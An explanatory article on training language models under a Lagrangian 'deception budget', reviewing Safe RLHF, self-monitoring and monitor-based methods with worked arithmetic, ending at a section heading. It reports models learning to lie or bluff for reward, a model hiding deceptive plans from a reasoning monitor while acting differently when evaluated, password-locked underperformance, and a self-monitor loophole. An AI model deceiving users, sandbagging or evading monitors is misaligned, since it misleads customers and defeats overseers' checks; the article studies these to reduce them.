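# Setting a deception budget in constrained reinforcement learning for language models

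## Why training might include a limit on deception

A deception budget is a limit, set by the designer before training, on how often a language model may deceive. Training then pushes the model to do its task as well as it can within that limit. A penalty that rises and falls during training enforces the limit. This is a special case of constrained reinforcement learning, which is decades old but has only recently, and rarely, been used against dishonesty.

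### How a reward can teach deception

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. Developers first train it on large amounts of text and then fine-tune it, usually in three stages, as summarised in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). First the model learns from good example answers. Then a separate reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can also come from another source, such as a software test or a sale.

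If developers push this last stage hard enough, it can produce odd text that happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. This penalty is called the KL term, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

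Nothing in this loop checks whether an answer is true. For example, a sales assistant might earn one point per sale and write eight pitches for a pair of headphones without noise cancelling, one of which falsely says they have it. If that pitch sells and most of the others do not, the update makes similar pitches more likely, even if nobody intended the lie.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a test of whether lies help sell a product. Four language models, acting as buyers, saw two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features added. All four chose the dishonest listing far more than half the time.

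*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) offers weak evidence that training models to make sales also makes them more deceptive. Two small open models wrote pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, simulated buyers chose between pairs of pitches, and the models were trained on the winners. In a second variant, the models also learned to predict the buyers' comments. A GPT-4o judge found more misrepresentation after both kinds of training. The share of pitches containing it rose from 2.28% to 2.41% and 2.60% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.91% to 1.43% and 1.27% for Qwen3-8B. These increases are small in absolute terms, and Qwen's came with almost no change in its win rate. The paper's headline figures, 6.3% more sales and 14.0% more deceptive marketing, come from different training variants. The training method was also simpler than standard reinforcement learning and had no KL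 term.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies tasks in which a model can either attempt a checkable answer or bluff. For example, a model asked whether a Python function is correct can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can verify. It can also answer "correct", which earns a reward without any check. When the function is buggy, answering "correct" therefore always earns a reward, while the honest answer earns one only if the counterexample works. Honesty should survive if the success rate of honest attempts, multiplied by their reward, exceeds the reward for bluffing. Across seven conditions with small models, no run above this threshold ended in collapse. In six of the seven, runs far enough below it collapsed into bluffing.

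In the same experiments, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) could still recover the truth on one of the logic tasks after honesty had collapsed, so training had changed what the model asserted without erasing what it represented. Raising the reward for the honest verdict helped only up to a point. When the expected reward for an honest attempt was three times the reward for a bluff, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. This is some reason to penalize deception directly instead of rewarding one kind of verdict.

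*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports counterevidence from small training experiments on customer-service agents, in which rewards that favoured the company did not increase lying beyond noise. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late checkpoint of reinforcement learning and finds that the late one's willingness to lie depended much more on what it believed its grader wanted. A commercial reward therefore does not seem to produce deception automatically. For training to reinforce deception, the model has to produce some deceptive answers, and those answers have to receive more reward than honest ones.

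### What counts as deception, and how often

An answer is deceptive here if it asserts something the model represents as false, or is designed to make the reader believe such a thing. An assistant that misremembers a product's battery life has made an honest mistake, which does not count as deception. It does count if the assistant gives the right figure in response to a neutral question but a longer one to a customer. A pitch for a product without noise cancelling is also deceptive if it never mentions the feature but dwells on how quiet the office will seem, in order to make the buyer believe the product has it.

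Published definitions differ over intent. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, call a statement a lie if the model that generated it believes it is false, whether or not the model intends to deceive. They distinguish lies from mistakes partly by checking whether the model answers truthfully once the pressure to lie is removed. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* gives a formal definition of deception, based on philosophy, for agents that deceive to reach their goals. The first definition is easier to apply in training because a designer can test a model's beliefs by asking a neutral question but has no comparable test of its intentions. By itself, it does not catch a misleading pitch that contains no false sentences.

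The deception rate is the share of answers, on a stated set of prompts, that are deceptive. It depends heavily on the prompts. KnownLieBench, the benchmark in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, first uses a neutral question to test whether a model can tell if, say, a customer is entitled to a refund. It scores the model for lying only on the cases the model got right. The model then deals with the customer under a private business incentive that never mentions lying. Across eighteen models, deception rates ranged from zero to about 54%. When the prompt told the model to deny the entitlement, Gemini-2.5-Flash's rate rose from 9% to 88% with the most distrustful simulated customers. A figure such as "2% deceptive" therefore means little without the prompts and the definition of deception used.

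### The limit as a constrained problem

Write r for the reward of an answer and c for its cost, which is 1 if the answer is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. The average of c is then the deception rate. With E for an average over prompts and answers, the designer's problem is:

maximise E[r] − β·KL, subject to E[c] ≤ ε

Here ε is the deception budget, the highest true deception rate that the designer permits. Nobody observes c directly during training. Instead, a trained cost model, separate from the reward model, scores each answer for dishonesty, and training applies a threshold, d, to those scores. The threshold equals the budget only if the cost model makes no errors. We assume for now that it makes none.

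The standard way to handle such a limit is to fold it into the objective. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L = E[r] − β·KL − λ(E[c] − ε), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the model to increase L and separately adjusts the multiplier λ to decrease L. If the deception rate is above ε, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers L, so λ rises. If the rate is below ε, λ falls, but never below zero.

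An honest answer earns r and a deceptive one earns r − λ, so the multiplier λ is the penalty per deceptive answer, in units of reward. The budget affects an answer's score only by determining whether λ goes up or down.

Training can settle in two ways. If the model stays within the budget without a penalty, λ is zero and the limit doesn't reduce reward, which makes a limit attractive when it is unclear whether deception increases reward. Otherwise, λ settles at the value that makes the deception rate equal ε. Chittepu and colleagues call this value a shadow price, the economists' term for what a little more of a scarce allowance is worth. When the budget binds, the model uses all of it, so a designer who permits a 2% deception rate should expect 2% rather than less.

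The alternative to a constraint is a fixed penalty weight, which the designer chooses before training and never changes. *TruthRL* (2025) uses fixed weights for correct answers, abstentions and factually wrong answers, although it targets factual error rather than deception. A fixed weight doesn't let the designer set the deception rate directly. A constraint does, because the designer specifies a limit on the rate and the training algorithm adjusts the weight to try to meet it.

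### A two-answer example

A deliberately small case shows how price and rate relate. All its figures are arithmetic worked out here from invented inputs, not measurements.

Suppose the sales assistant can give only two answers to a prompt, one honest and one deceptive. The starting model gives the deceptive answer with probability p₀ = 0.2. Deception earns an extra reward of g = 1, and the KL coefficient is β = 0.1. We want to find p, the probability of deception after training, for a given λ.

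Chittepu and colleagues prove the general result that the example needs. For a fixed λ, the best model takes the starting probability of each answer, multiplies it by exp((r − λc)/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the honest answer earns r₀, the two unscaled weights are:

- deceptive: p₀ · exp((r₀ + g − λ)/β)
- honest: (1 − p₀) · exp(r₀/β)

Dividing the first by the second removes both r₀ and the rescaling:

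p/(1 − p) = p₀/(1 − p₀) · exp((g − λ)/β)

The logarithm of p/(1 − p) is called the logit of p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

logit p = logit p₀ + (g − λ)/β

Now set a budget of 2%. The logit of 0.02 is −3.89 and the logit of 0.2 is −1.39, so (1 − λ)/0.1 must equal −2.51 (the difference before rounding). That gives λ ≈ 1.25. Other prices give other rates:

| Price per deceptive answer (λ) | Deception rate after training |
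|---|---|
| 0 | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% |
| 0.9 | 40.5% |
| 1.0 | 20.0% |
| 1.1 | 8.4% |
| 1.25 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 0.17% |

*Illustrative arithmetic from the formula above.*

With no penalty, a model that deceived one time in five ends up deceiving almost every time. A penalty of 1 exactly cancels the bonus and leaves the model at 20%, so a designer who matched the penalty to the gain from lying would end up with ten times the permitted rate. Reaching the permitted rate takes a further 0.25 because the KL term also resists moving the model away from its starting behavior, which includes a good deal of deception.

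The deception rate changes mostly within a narrow range of penalties. A penalty λ of half the bonus barely reduces deception, while raising λ from 1.0 to 1.1 more than halves the rate. This range narrows as the KL coefficient β shrinks. With no KL term, the model always deceives when λ is below g and never does when λ is above it, so no penalty reliably produces a 2% rate. When β is positive, the formula's rate approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it at any finite λ.

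Real training is messier than this example. A model has countless possible answers, g varies from prompt to prompt, and the formula describes a perfect optimum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that practical algorithms only approximate the best model for a given λ and alternate that step with updates to λ. The example shows which way things move and roughly why, but it should not be used to predict the results of a real training run.

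### Where the method comes from

The mathematics predates language models. A Markov decision process models step-by-step choices in which each action earns a reward and changes the situation. A constrained one adds costs and sets a limit on each. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) credits that formalisation to Altman in 1999. It also describes a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues that used constraints in language-model training to stop models from over-exploiting flawed reward models, rather than to limit deception.

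Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to safety in *Safe RLHF*. They describe their work as the first to combine constrained ("safe") reinforcement learning with training from human feedback, and they used separate reward and cost models and an adjustable multiplier. Their cost model scored harmful content in fourteen categories, but not dishonesty. Chittepu and colleagues' own work, and the later work they list as building on *Safe RLHF*, also concern harm. Nearly all the experience with these methods therefore comes from limiting harm, which is a different problem from limiting deception because a harmful answer can be sincere and a deceptive sales pitch can look harmless to anyone who does not know the product.

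*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reduce deceptive behaviour in conversation, but a short, incomplete search found only one paper that sets a Lagrangian constraint against deception. *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to comment on its own written reasoning. The comment earns a reward of zero if it flags no deception and a negative reward if it does. The constraint requires this reward to be at least zero, so it bans flagged deception rather than setting a budget for it. Since the average reward can never rise above zero, an ordinary update rule would raise the multiplier or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

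The paper's reinforcement-learning experiment trained Gemma-3-12B for 150 steps, with a reward for helpfulness alone and prompts that distinguished evaluation from deployment. A GPT-4o judge measured how often the reasoning was deceptive, and a reward model measured how differently the trained model performed in the two situations. An outside monitor of the reasoning reduced the visible deception, but the performance gap kept widening. Self-monitoring kept both lower. This result is encouraging for self-monitoring, but it cannot show what the multiplier contributed, because the comparison changed the monitor. The paper's headline figure, a 43.8% reduction in deceptive tendency, comes from supervised fine-tuning of other models without the constraint. The search found no examples of training a model to a stated deception rate above zero.

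## Training under a deception constraint, step by step

*Safe RLHF*, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, is still the usual template for training a language model under a limit, and Chittepu and colleagues started from it in 2026. In each round, the current model answers a set of prompts, people label the answers, and the labels train a reward model and a cost model. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model using both. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model fine-tuned on 52,000 example instructions. They chose it partly because it produced both harmful and harmless answers, sometimes to the same prompt.

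All their measurements concern harmful content. A designer who wants to limit deception can keep most of the method but needs a different kind of label. Several of the published settings also no longer make sense when the cost is a yes-or-no judgement of dishonesty.

### Labelling answers twice

The model wrote three to six answers to each prompt. Labellers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of fourteen categories. They then compared answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, a model asked how to become a serial killer might produce well-organised instructions or a refusal. Labellers would rank the instructions higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness. A labeller who has to pick one overall winner must decide how much harm to accept for more helpfulness, and labellers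 will disagree about that.

Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the labels somewhat more consistent. Labellers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the single preference with ordinary reinforcement learning, it became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under *Safe RLHF*.

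Labelling honesty separately from pitch quality should also help with a sales assistant. A labeller asked only which of two headphone pitches is better may well choose the one that invents noise cancelling, because it is more persuasive. A separate question about honesty removes that temptation, but the labeller may still be unable to answer it. Labellers can recognise instructions for building a weapon by reading them, but they can't tell from a false battery life whether the model lied or made a mistake.

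Two of the fourteen harm categories come close to dishonesty. One covers unethical conduct "such as lying or cheating", and the other covers misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. Labellers could apply either without knowing what the model believed, so neither can serve as a label for deception.

### Finding out what the model believes

A designer can get evidence of what a model believes by asking it the same question without the incentive to lie. Wang and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions for Claude Sonnet 3.7, keeping those it answered correctly after a neutral prompt but incorrectly after a prompt implying that the user wanted to cause harm. Only the context had changed, so the wrong answers were probably not due to ignorance.

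For the sales assistant, a designer could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model several times, with no mention of selling, whether the headphones have noise cancelling.
2. Set the case aside if the answers disagree with one another, since the model then has no clear belief to contradict.
3. Ask for the sales pitch, with the incentive in place.
4. Give the labeller both the pitch and the neutral answers, and ask whether the pitch contradicts them or tries to make the buyer believe something that does.

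The labeller compares the pitch with the neutral answers and not with the product sheet, so that honest mistakes do not count.

Ji and colleagues use a similar comparison in DeceptionBench, a set of 180 scenarios. A neutral prompt first draws out the model's view. A second prompt adds a goal that conflicts with that view, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o marks the case as deceptive if the reasoning agrees with the neutral view but the answer departs from it. This procedure matched human judgements better than asking a language model whether the answer was deceptive. However, it would miss deception if the model also gave the false claim in its reasoning.

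Their guide for human labellers counts omissions as deception when they are likely to mislead the user. It excludes errors caused by limited ability or outdated knowledge, justified refusals, and answers that admit uncertainty. It also counts knowingly steering a user towards harmful advice as deception, which mixes harm into the definition. A designer who wants the budget to cover only dishonesty should remove that criterion.

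Some cases remain unclear even after a neutral question. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password it gave worse answers, but it might have believed them, or had no settled belief in that context. Still without the password, the researchers showed the model its own solutions and asked whether they contained false statements. Its judgements separated true from false fairly well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also had the model write the user's next message. These messages contained an admission of error after 77% of the incorrect solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues call their overall evidence significant but not definitive. Labellers therefore need an "unclear" option, and leaving those answers out of the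 cost model's training data seems safer than forcing a verdict.

When a pitch misleads without a false sentence, the labeller also needs evidence of what the buyer comes to believe. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* describes a system that tracks the listener's beliefs during a conversation and can use them to calculate a penalty at the end. A simulated buyer could read the headphones pitch and then say whether the product has noise cancelling. If the buyer says yes and the seller model had said no when asked neutrally, the pitch is worth checking for deception, though the buyer may have misread an honest pitch.

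### Training the cost model

Dai and colleagues built their cost model from LLaMA-7B, the model underlying Alpaca, by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number. This number is the answer's cost, C. The training data consisted of pairs of answers to the same prompt. Let y₁ be the more harmful answer in a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The loss for a pair is:

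−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·C(y₂))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The first term ranks the answers and is small when the more harmful one has the higher cost. The other two terms classify the answers as safe or unsafe, and are small when unsafe answers score above zero and safe ones score below it. In later rounds, a small added penalty on the squared scores kept the scores from growing too large.

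The ranking term cannot fix where zero lies, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose both answers are unsafe and score 3 and 1. The three terms in the formula are then 0.13, 0.05 and 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Subtracting 4 from both scores leaves the ranking term at 0.13, but the total rises to 4.49 because two unsafe answers now have scores on the safe side of zero. Without a fixed zero, a limit on the average cost would have no clear meaning and the multiplier would have no sensible target.

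Both kinds of term seem to matter. When Dai and colleagues used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. If they had instead removed the classification terms, and the multiplier's updates with them, the method would have reduced to a fixed penalty weight.

For dishonesty, the classification terms carry over, with s equal to +1 for a deceptive answer and −1 for an honest one. The ranking term fits less well. A pitch that invents noise cancelling seems worse than one that overstates the battery life by an hour, but a deception rate counts each as one deceptive answer. One option is to train the cost model with all three terms, then convert its score to 1 if it is above zero and to 0 otherwise. The ranking helps the cost model learn without changing what counts against the budget. This is a design suggestion, not a published result.

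The cost model also needs the evidence that the labeller had. In *Safe RLHF*, its input is the prompt and the answer, which are often enough to recognise harm. But a headphone pitch alone doesn't show whether the headphones have noise cancelling or whether the seller model believes they do. A cost model given only the pitch would have to rely on style, and might learn to penalise enthusiasm. Adding the seller model's neutral answers to the input would avoid this, but would require generating them during training.

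### From a limit on every answer to a limit on the average

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, because it sees only a sample of the possible answers. They therefore limited the average:

E[C] ≤ d

In this notation d is the threshold itself. The paper uses the same letter with the opposite sign.

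Averaging makes the constraint considerably weaker because scores can go far below zero. Nine answers that score −5 and one that scores 20 average −2.5, which satisfies a threshold of 0 despite the one extremely harmful answer. Real scores vary widely. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) drew 2,000 prompts from a harm dataset and generated five answers to each with Beaver-v1, the model from the first round of *Safe RLHF*. The average score was −11.64, with a spread of ±10.14. They note that the constraint acts on the expected score and puts little weight on how much scores vary.

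A deception budget should not allow this kind of offsetting, because being unusually frank with nine customers doesn't make up for lying to the tenth. If each answer's cost is either 0 or 1, no answer can score below zero and offset another, and a threshold of 0.02 means that the cost model may flag at most 2% of answers. The average scores that *Safe RLHF* limits can't be read as a percentage of flagged answers.

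### Updating the language model

With both models trained, the language model answers the prompts again and each answer gets a reward and a cost. Dai and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that restrains how far each update can move the model. Leaving aside the KL term, the update tries to increase:

(r − λC)/(1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. With λ = 1, each has a weight of one half; with λ = 3, the reward has a weight of one quarter and the cost three quarters. The cost still counts λ times as much as the reward. The division keeps a large λ from producing very large updates. As λ rises, the weight on the task reward shrinks, while the weight on the cost stays below one.

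The KL term needs some care here. Dai and colleagues charge half of it to the reward and half to the cost, so that the reward becomes r − (β/2)·KL and the cost becomes C + (β/2)·KL. Combining these and dividing by 1 + λ gives:

(r − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)·KL

Multiplying this by 1 + λ gives the standard Lagrangian, except that the KL coefficient is β(1 + λ)/2 instead of β. The two coefficients are equal at λ = 1. As λ rises above 1, the KL term ties the model more strongly to its starting behaviour.

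The two-answer example shows what this does to a deception budget. The following figures are arithmetic from that example and not measurements. The formula for the deception rate becomes:

logit p = logit p₀ + 2(g − λ)/(β(1 + λ))

With the earlier inputs (p₀ = 0.2, g = 1, β = 0.1), a 2% deception rate needs a multiplier of about 1.29, slightly more than the 1.25 needed before. But the last term has a lower limit of −2/β, which it approaches as λ grows. If β were 1, the deception rate could never fall below about 3.3%, so no multiplier could meet a 2% budget. Under the standard Lagrangian, some multiplier always could. A designer who uses a cost of 0 or 1 with this version of the update should therefore check that β is small enough, or multiply the cost by a constant. The problem is less likely to arise with the harm scores, which can differ by 20 points or more between answers.

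*Safe RLHF* also adds a supervised loss that keeps the model close to a set of example answers. This loss is not divided by 1 + λ, so its strength stays the same when the multiplier λ changes. If the example answers include exaggerated sales copy, the loss will pull the model towards deception at every value of λ. For a deception constraint, the examples need the same honesty check as the training answers.

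### Updating the multiplier

After updating the language model, the algorithm compares a moving average of recent costs with the threshold and adjusts the multiplier:

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α·λ·(average cost − d)

The learning rate α sets the step size. The update is dual ascent, the usual method of raising and lowering the multiplier, applied to the logarithm of λ. The extra factor of λ comes from the chain rule. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive without a separate rule. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* describes the more common method, which changes λ itself in proportion to the violation and resets it to zero if the step would make it negative.

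The logarithmic update reacts slowly when λ is small. For small steps, the change in λ is roughly α·λ²·(average cost − d), so the same violation moves the multiplier a hundred times less at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1. The common method takes the same step at either value. For example, a sales assistant might stay honest early in training, letting the multiplier drift down to 0.1. If the assistant then discovers a lie that increases sales, the penalty will take a long time to recover.

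The published learning rates also depend on the scale of the harm scores. With α = 0.04, the value from the second and third rounds, and λ starting at 1, an average harm score 5 points above the threshold raises λ to 1.22 in one update. If the cost is instead 0 or 1, the threshold is 2% and the measured deception rate is 7%, the excess is only 0.05, and one update raises λ to 1.002. If that excess stayed the same, λ would take about 100 updates to reach 1.25, the value needed in the two-answer example under the standard Lagrangian. These figures are illustrative calculations from the update rule. A designer who copied the settings unchanged might finish training before the constraint had much effect.

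The moving average is also noisier for a rare event. A run script on Hugging Face for the *Safe RLHF* code averages the cost over 128 answers. At a 2% deception rate, 128 answers contain two or three deceptive ones on average, and one more or less changes the measured rate by 0.8 percentage points. The script also caps the multiplier at 5 and uses a learning rate of 0.1, so its settings differ from the paper's.

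### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues changed several settings between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average cost (d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Initial multiplier (λ) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient (β) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on the example answers | 8 | 2 | 1 |

*Settings from Dai and colleagues, for harmful content.*

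Human labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful. After the third round, the figure was 2.45%. The final model was also more helpful than Alpaca-7B in both human and GPT-4 comparisons, so it had not become safe merely by refusing everything. The third round mainly improved reward while harmfulness stayed low, as a multiplier should allow once the model is within the limit on harm.

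The constraint was only one cause of this fall. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts that had elicited harmful answers. Labellers judged the model's new answers, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on those judgements. They also tightened the threshold and reduced the weight on the example answers. Dai and colleagues report no three-round run that kept the constraint but left out the new prompts, or the reverse, so the separate contributions are unknown. They credit the attacks with helping to make the models less harmful. The evaluation set also included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so it partly tested the kinds of weakness the researchers had been trying to fix.

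The KL term's reference point also changed each round, to the model that the previous round had produced. In the two-answer example, a model that begins at a 20% deception rate needs a multiplier of 1.25 to reach 2%. If a second round starts from the 2% model, a multiplier of 1.0 is enough to keep it there, because the KL term now penalises moving away from the lower rate. This is again only arithmetic from the example, but it suggests that repeated rounds can reach a given deception rate with smaller penalties than a single round would need.

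To test for deception, researchers would give the model incentives to deceive rather than ask about forbidden topics. They might tell the sales assistant that it is about to miss its target, that the customer never checks specifications, or that a rival product has the missing feature. Some attacks on harmfulness also have close counterparts for deception. An early model refused to name an ideal murder weapon but described suitable knives and guns while refusing. Similarly, a pitch could admit in one sentence that the headphones lack noise cancelling and imply everywhere else that they have it. The cost model needs examples like this because a model under pressure to be both honest and persuasive may end up writing such pitches.

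The second measurement from Liu and colleagues makes the first round look less successful. Beaver-v1's threshold was 0, so its average cost of −11.64 was far inside the limit, but its average reward was only 0.39. Their own method, which replaces reinforcement learning with direct training on pairs of answers, achieved a reward of 4.26 at a cost of −0.58. The results aren't directly comparable, because Beaver-v1 was trained from Alpaca-7B and their models from Llama-2-7B, and the evaluation prompts differed from those used to update Beaver-v1's multiplier. But they show that a trained model may not end up at its threshold, even when the limit binds and an ideal model would. A model that ends far inside its limit may have given up reward unnecessarily.

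Liu and colleagues' method uses less compute, and they argue that it is more stable. It rescores existing pairs of answers with r − λC, trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, and then adjusts λ. This suits constraints on harm, because large collections of answers labelled for harm exist. It seems less suited to deception that emerges because of reinforcement learning, since a fixed collection may not include the lies a model would discover during training.

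### A constraint on deceptive reasoning

Ji and colleagues call their self-monitoring framework CoT Monitor+, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The model writes its comment between the reasoning and the answer. With R_a for the reward on the answer and R_s for the reward based on the comment, the objective is:

maximise E[R_a], subject to R_s ≥ 0 for every output

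As in *Safe RLHF*, the training objective, E[R_a] + λ·E[R_s], replaces the limit on each output with a limit on the average R_s across outputs. Averaging does not loosen the limit here, because R_s is never positive, so no output can offset a flagged one.

The comments came from supervised training on BeaverTails, a dataset of questions about harmful topics. GPT-4o wrote comments on reasoning about these questions, and people corrected them. In a published example, the user wants instructions for making bleach and ammonia at home. The comment discusses toxic fumes and explosions, then labels the reasoning "safe". The constraint's signal is therefore partly about harm, although the paper presents it as a signal of deception.

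In the 150-step run on Gemma-3-12B, the prompts came from another set of harmful questions, so a reward for helpfulness alone conflicted with the model's earlier safety training. Ji and colleagues compared three ways of monitoring the model:

| What the reward took into account | Deceptive reasoning | Difference between evaluation and deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer only | Rose steadily | Widened |
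| The answer and an outside monitor's verdict on the reasoning | Fell substantially | Still widened considerably |
| The answer and the model's own comment on its reasoning | Fell substantially, after an early rise | Stayed smaller |

*Results from Ji and colleagues. The last column refers to the model's performance.*

The outside monitor was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model than the one in training. Ji and colleagues interpret its mixed result to mean that the trained model learned to keep deceptive plans out of its visible reasoning while continuing to behave differently in evaluation and deployment. That fits the data, though the experiment didn't observe the hidden plans directly.

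Self-monitoring has a loophole, since a model can avoid the penalty by always commenting that its reasoning is fine. To prevent this, the researchers took the labels from a separate copy of the self-monitor and updated that copy only every 15 steps. This makes the loophole harder to exploit within a short run. The copy would have changed about ten times over 150 steps, and a longer run would give the model more opportunity to shift its own standards.

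This experiment has two further limitations for designers. It measured how often the model's reasoning was deceptive, while a deception budget limits how often its answers are. The published training settings also include learning rates, batch sizes and a KL coefficient of 0.001, but not the initial multiplier, its learning rate or the size of the penalty for a flagged output. The run therefore shows that someone has trained a model with this kind of objective, but designers would have to choose those missing settings themselves.

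The paper's headline 43.8% reduction in deception came from supervised fine-tuning, which used no multiplier. On DeceptionBench, the deception rate fell from 37.4% to 20.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.2% to 15.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, relative to the original models with written reasoning. These reductions of 44.9% and 42.6% average to the headline figure. Models trained on the same reasoning and answers without the comments are a fairer baseline for measuring the comments' effect, and their rates were 24.6% for Llama and 26.1% for Qwen. The comments therefore seem to account for about 4 percentage points of the improvement for Llama and 10 for Qwen.

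Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that self-monitoring works only if a model detects and discloses its own faults. They instead train a separate monitor alongside the model. The monitor reads the complete record of a task, including any tool use, and identifies what was deceptive. A fixed verifier checks this claim against the record. If the claim is correct, the monitor receives a reward and the model receives a penalty. If the monitor reports a false fault or misses a real one, it loses reward. Because the monitor keeps learning, it can adapt as the model finds new ways to deceive, whereas the cost model in *Safe RLHF* stays the same for a whole round.

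Li and colleagues tested small models on role-playing, search and shopping tasks, and report a 26.0% improvement over the strongest alternative at reducing deception in role-play. They also prove that the ideal outcome involves no deception if the verifier's errors are small enough and the penalty outweighs whatever the model gains by deceiving. This approach avoids some of the difficulty of establishing what the model believed, because a labeller can check its claims against the record of the task. If a shopping agent claims to have compared five products but its log shows that it opened only one, a labeller can see that the claim is false without asking a neutral question. A sales pitch leaves no such log, so the designer still has to find out what the model believed.

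## Choosing the permitted deception rate

With labels and a cost model in place, the designer must choose ε, the highest deception rate to permit. The 2% in the two-answer example was arbitrary. Choosing a real figure raises the ethical question of whether to permit any deception at all, and a technical one, because training behaves differently when the limit is exactly zero. We again assume that the cost model makes no errors, so the threshold equals the budget.

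### What the number counts

A limit on an average score cannot fix the probability of harmful answers, although Dai and colleagues introduce their threshold as a way to control it. Scores above zero count as harmful. A model meets the threshold of −3 from their later rounds if every answer scores −3, but also if 90% of answers score −4 and 10% score +6. If no answer can score below −12, an average of −3 guarantees only that at least a quarter of the answers are on the safe side. The researchers therefore observed the 2.45% rate of harmful answers after the third round rather than setting it in advance.

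The cost of 0 or 1 from the previous section does limit the rate of deceptive answers, and reinforcement learning can use it because it needs only a number for each sampled answer. But a slightly misleading pitch gets the same cost as an outright lie, so the model gets no signal when it moves from one towards the other. The cost model's estimated probability of deception, σ(C), gives a smoother signal. A designer could train the language model on this probability and update the multiplier using the count of deceptive answers, so that the limit still applies to a share of answers. This combination is only a suggestion and would need testing on dishonesty.

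The designer also has to decide whether to limit deception per claim or per answer, because the two limits could lead to quite different judgements of the same model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gives an example involving factual errors rather than deception. On conversations that users had flagged for errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims per answer.

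A deception rate that is low per answer can be much higher per conversation. If 2% of answers are deceptive and the answers are independent, a customer who receives 20 of them has about a one-in-three chance of being deceived at least once. This calculation is only illustrative, because real lies probably cluster, and a low average rate is compatible with many lies to a few customers. It still seems useful to state the budget per answer and calculate the resulting risk to one customer.

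### The case for zero

A customer who buys headphones because the assistant invented a feature has grounds for complaint, even if the assistant was honest in the other 98% of its pitches. On this view, a model must not deceive people, and better performance cannot make up for doing so.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, distinguish preferences, which a designer may trade against performance, from requirements, which the model must meet. They warn that if designers enforce a ban on unsafe answers through a fixed penalty weight, the model may end up giving a few unsafe answers for a modest gain in helpfulness. They object mainly that the fixed weight hides this trade. A developer who sets a 2% deception budget makes a similar trade openly, which is better because outsiders can check the stated level and object if it is raised. This is a reason to state a number,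 but not a reason to choose 2% over zero.

A stated allowance can also make some deception seem acceptable. A team with a 2% budget has little reason to investigate a measured rate of 1.9%. Training also tends to use up the whole budget, because the penalty relaxes when the deception rate is below it. A model whose rate drops to 1% may therefore resume lies it had stopped telling. With a budget of zero, the penalty never relaxes for this reason.

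xAI (2025) published a framework in December that shows how far an allowance can drift from the rule it is meant to support. The company instructs its models not to deceive or deliberately mislead users. Yet its criterion for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model could break the instruction in 49% of those cases and still qualify.

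### The case for a small allowance

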